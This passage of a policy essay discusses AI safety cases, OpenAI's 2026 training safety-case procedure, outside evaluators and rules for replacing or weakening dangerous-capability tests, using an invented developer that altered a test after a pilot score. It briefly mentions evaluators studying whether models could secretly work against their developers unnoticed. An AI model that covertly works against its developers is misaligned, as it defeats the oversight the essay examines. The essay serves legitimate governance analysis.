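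*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes how a developer's safety argument would have to change as models improve. For current systems, the developer could argue that the model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. For much more dangerous ones, the developer would have to show that its safeguards work or that the model won't use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. A test the developer promised to run could therefore lose its purpose when the argument changes, even if the test still works. The developer should then say that it has changed the argument, because just replacing the test would hide that.

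Safety engineers have also started to examine the safety cases that AI researchers are producing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) draws on established practice in other industries to call for a rethink of the foundations of AI safety cases. Habli has also defended safety cases against their critics.

In late September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for its own safety cases, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company proposes requiring structured safety documents before it continues any reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its most advanced models. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

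The procedure is fairly demanding. A member of another team writes a dissenting report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk independently, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the training, according to Chinese journalist Bu Shuqing in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI is supposed to start a plan to pause every affected training run. A dropped test could trigger the same review.

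Assigning someone to dissent is a sensible answer to confirmation bias. The NRC learned of John Ma's objection to the AP1000's wall because he chose to make it, whereas OpenAI would get an objection every time. Assigned dissent could become a routine that nobody takes seriously, so OpenAI should publish how often a dissenting report changes a decision. Everyone with a veto also works for OpenAI, and the guidelines don't cover release, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes.

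OpenAI thus accepts a form of prior approval as long as its own people give it, but it was more reluctant to accept approval by outsiders. The international standards it proposed in the same month were not meant to be a system of licensing, model approval or compulsory testing before release, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026).

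At the end of November, OpenAI's leaders proposed capability limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that companies' perplexity figures are hard to compare and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI published. Such limits would need change control from the start, because a developer could alter its score by measuring perplexity on different text.

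Anthropic wants to keep its own promises flexible while supporting binding rules for all AI companies. These positions are compatible because a strict promise puts the company that makes it at a disadvantage, while a law also binds its competitors. Amodei argues that a single company going back on its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. In February, Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause, which makes the argument slightly awkward coming from Anthropic but also supports his point.

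Amodei's proposals have had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026). President Trump has argued for lighter rules, saying that China might otherwise catch up. Others think Amodei asks for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Better rules about substitute tests would not settle the matter for them, because they don't want anyone to build such a system.

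### Middle positions

Several options fall between disclosure alone and approval for every change. The table applies four of them to Larch, the invented developer that dropped 50 leaked questions from its biology test after seeing a worrying pilot score.

| Middle position | What Larch would have had to do | Where it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement rules written in advance | Bring in reserve questions on the same topics, as its framework already specified | Nobody foresaw a leak |
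| Approval only for changes that weaken a test | Ask permission, because one topic had almost disappeared | Larch insists that the change is neutral |
| Sign-off by outside evaluators | Get independent biologists to accept the 150 questions before the final run | Few qualified people are independent |
| Danger assumed | Apply the safeguards for a model that had failed | The safeguards are weak, or Larch publishes the weights |

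Replacement rules are the easiest to adopt, because a developer can add them to its own framework immediately. They could specify when a test is no longer useful, how many older models must be tested on both the old and new versions, and what happens if the replacement isn't ready. An industry body could write the rules for everyone, so that no developer would decide when to retire its own test. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

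Limiting approval to changes that weaken a test would save reviewers a great deal of work, but someone has to decide which changes those are. American nuclear companies often make that judgment themselves. AI rules could instead list changes that always count as weakening:

- removing a topic or a type of task
- loosening the pass mark
- giving the model less computing time, fewer tools or weaker prompting
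- using results from an older model
- changing anything after seeing a score, including a pilot score

The last of these would also cover some harmless corrections. Larch's leaked questions did need to be removed, and a reviewer might have agreed within a day. But a company that has seen the score is badly placed to judge whether its correction is harmless, so the extra day seems worthwhile. Changes that just give a model more chance to show what it can do would need only disclosure.

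Outside evaluators are beginning to get the access they would need to approve substitute evidence. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. It will publish its methods and conclusions, including a list of questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions.

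These terms are better than outsiders usually get, but Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The evaluators' job is also only to report on OpenAI's evidence. To sign off on a substitute for a promised test, they would need the power to refuse it. They would also need to see the proposed change before the results, and a refusal should not put their next contract at risk.

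Assuming that a model is dangerous helps most with delay, because the developer can add protections without waiting for a definitive test. In August 2026 OpenAI applied its strictest controls to Astra because the model might have critical cyberattack abilities, before establishing that it did. Many training and testing jobs had to wait until OpenAI had moved them to more secure systems. Monitoring was also expensive, adding about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

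Combining this with required approval for changes that weaken a test would answer most of the objections. A developer that wanted to weaken a test could either wait for approval or apply the stricter safeguards at once and proceed. A slow review would then cost the developer money without stopping the release, and a developer with no adequate test would still have a safe option. The arrangement would not work for models whose weights anyone can download. For other models, the developer should still need approval before weakening any test of the safeguards themselves.
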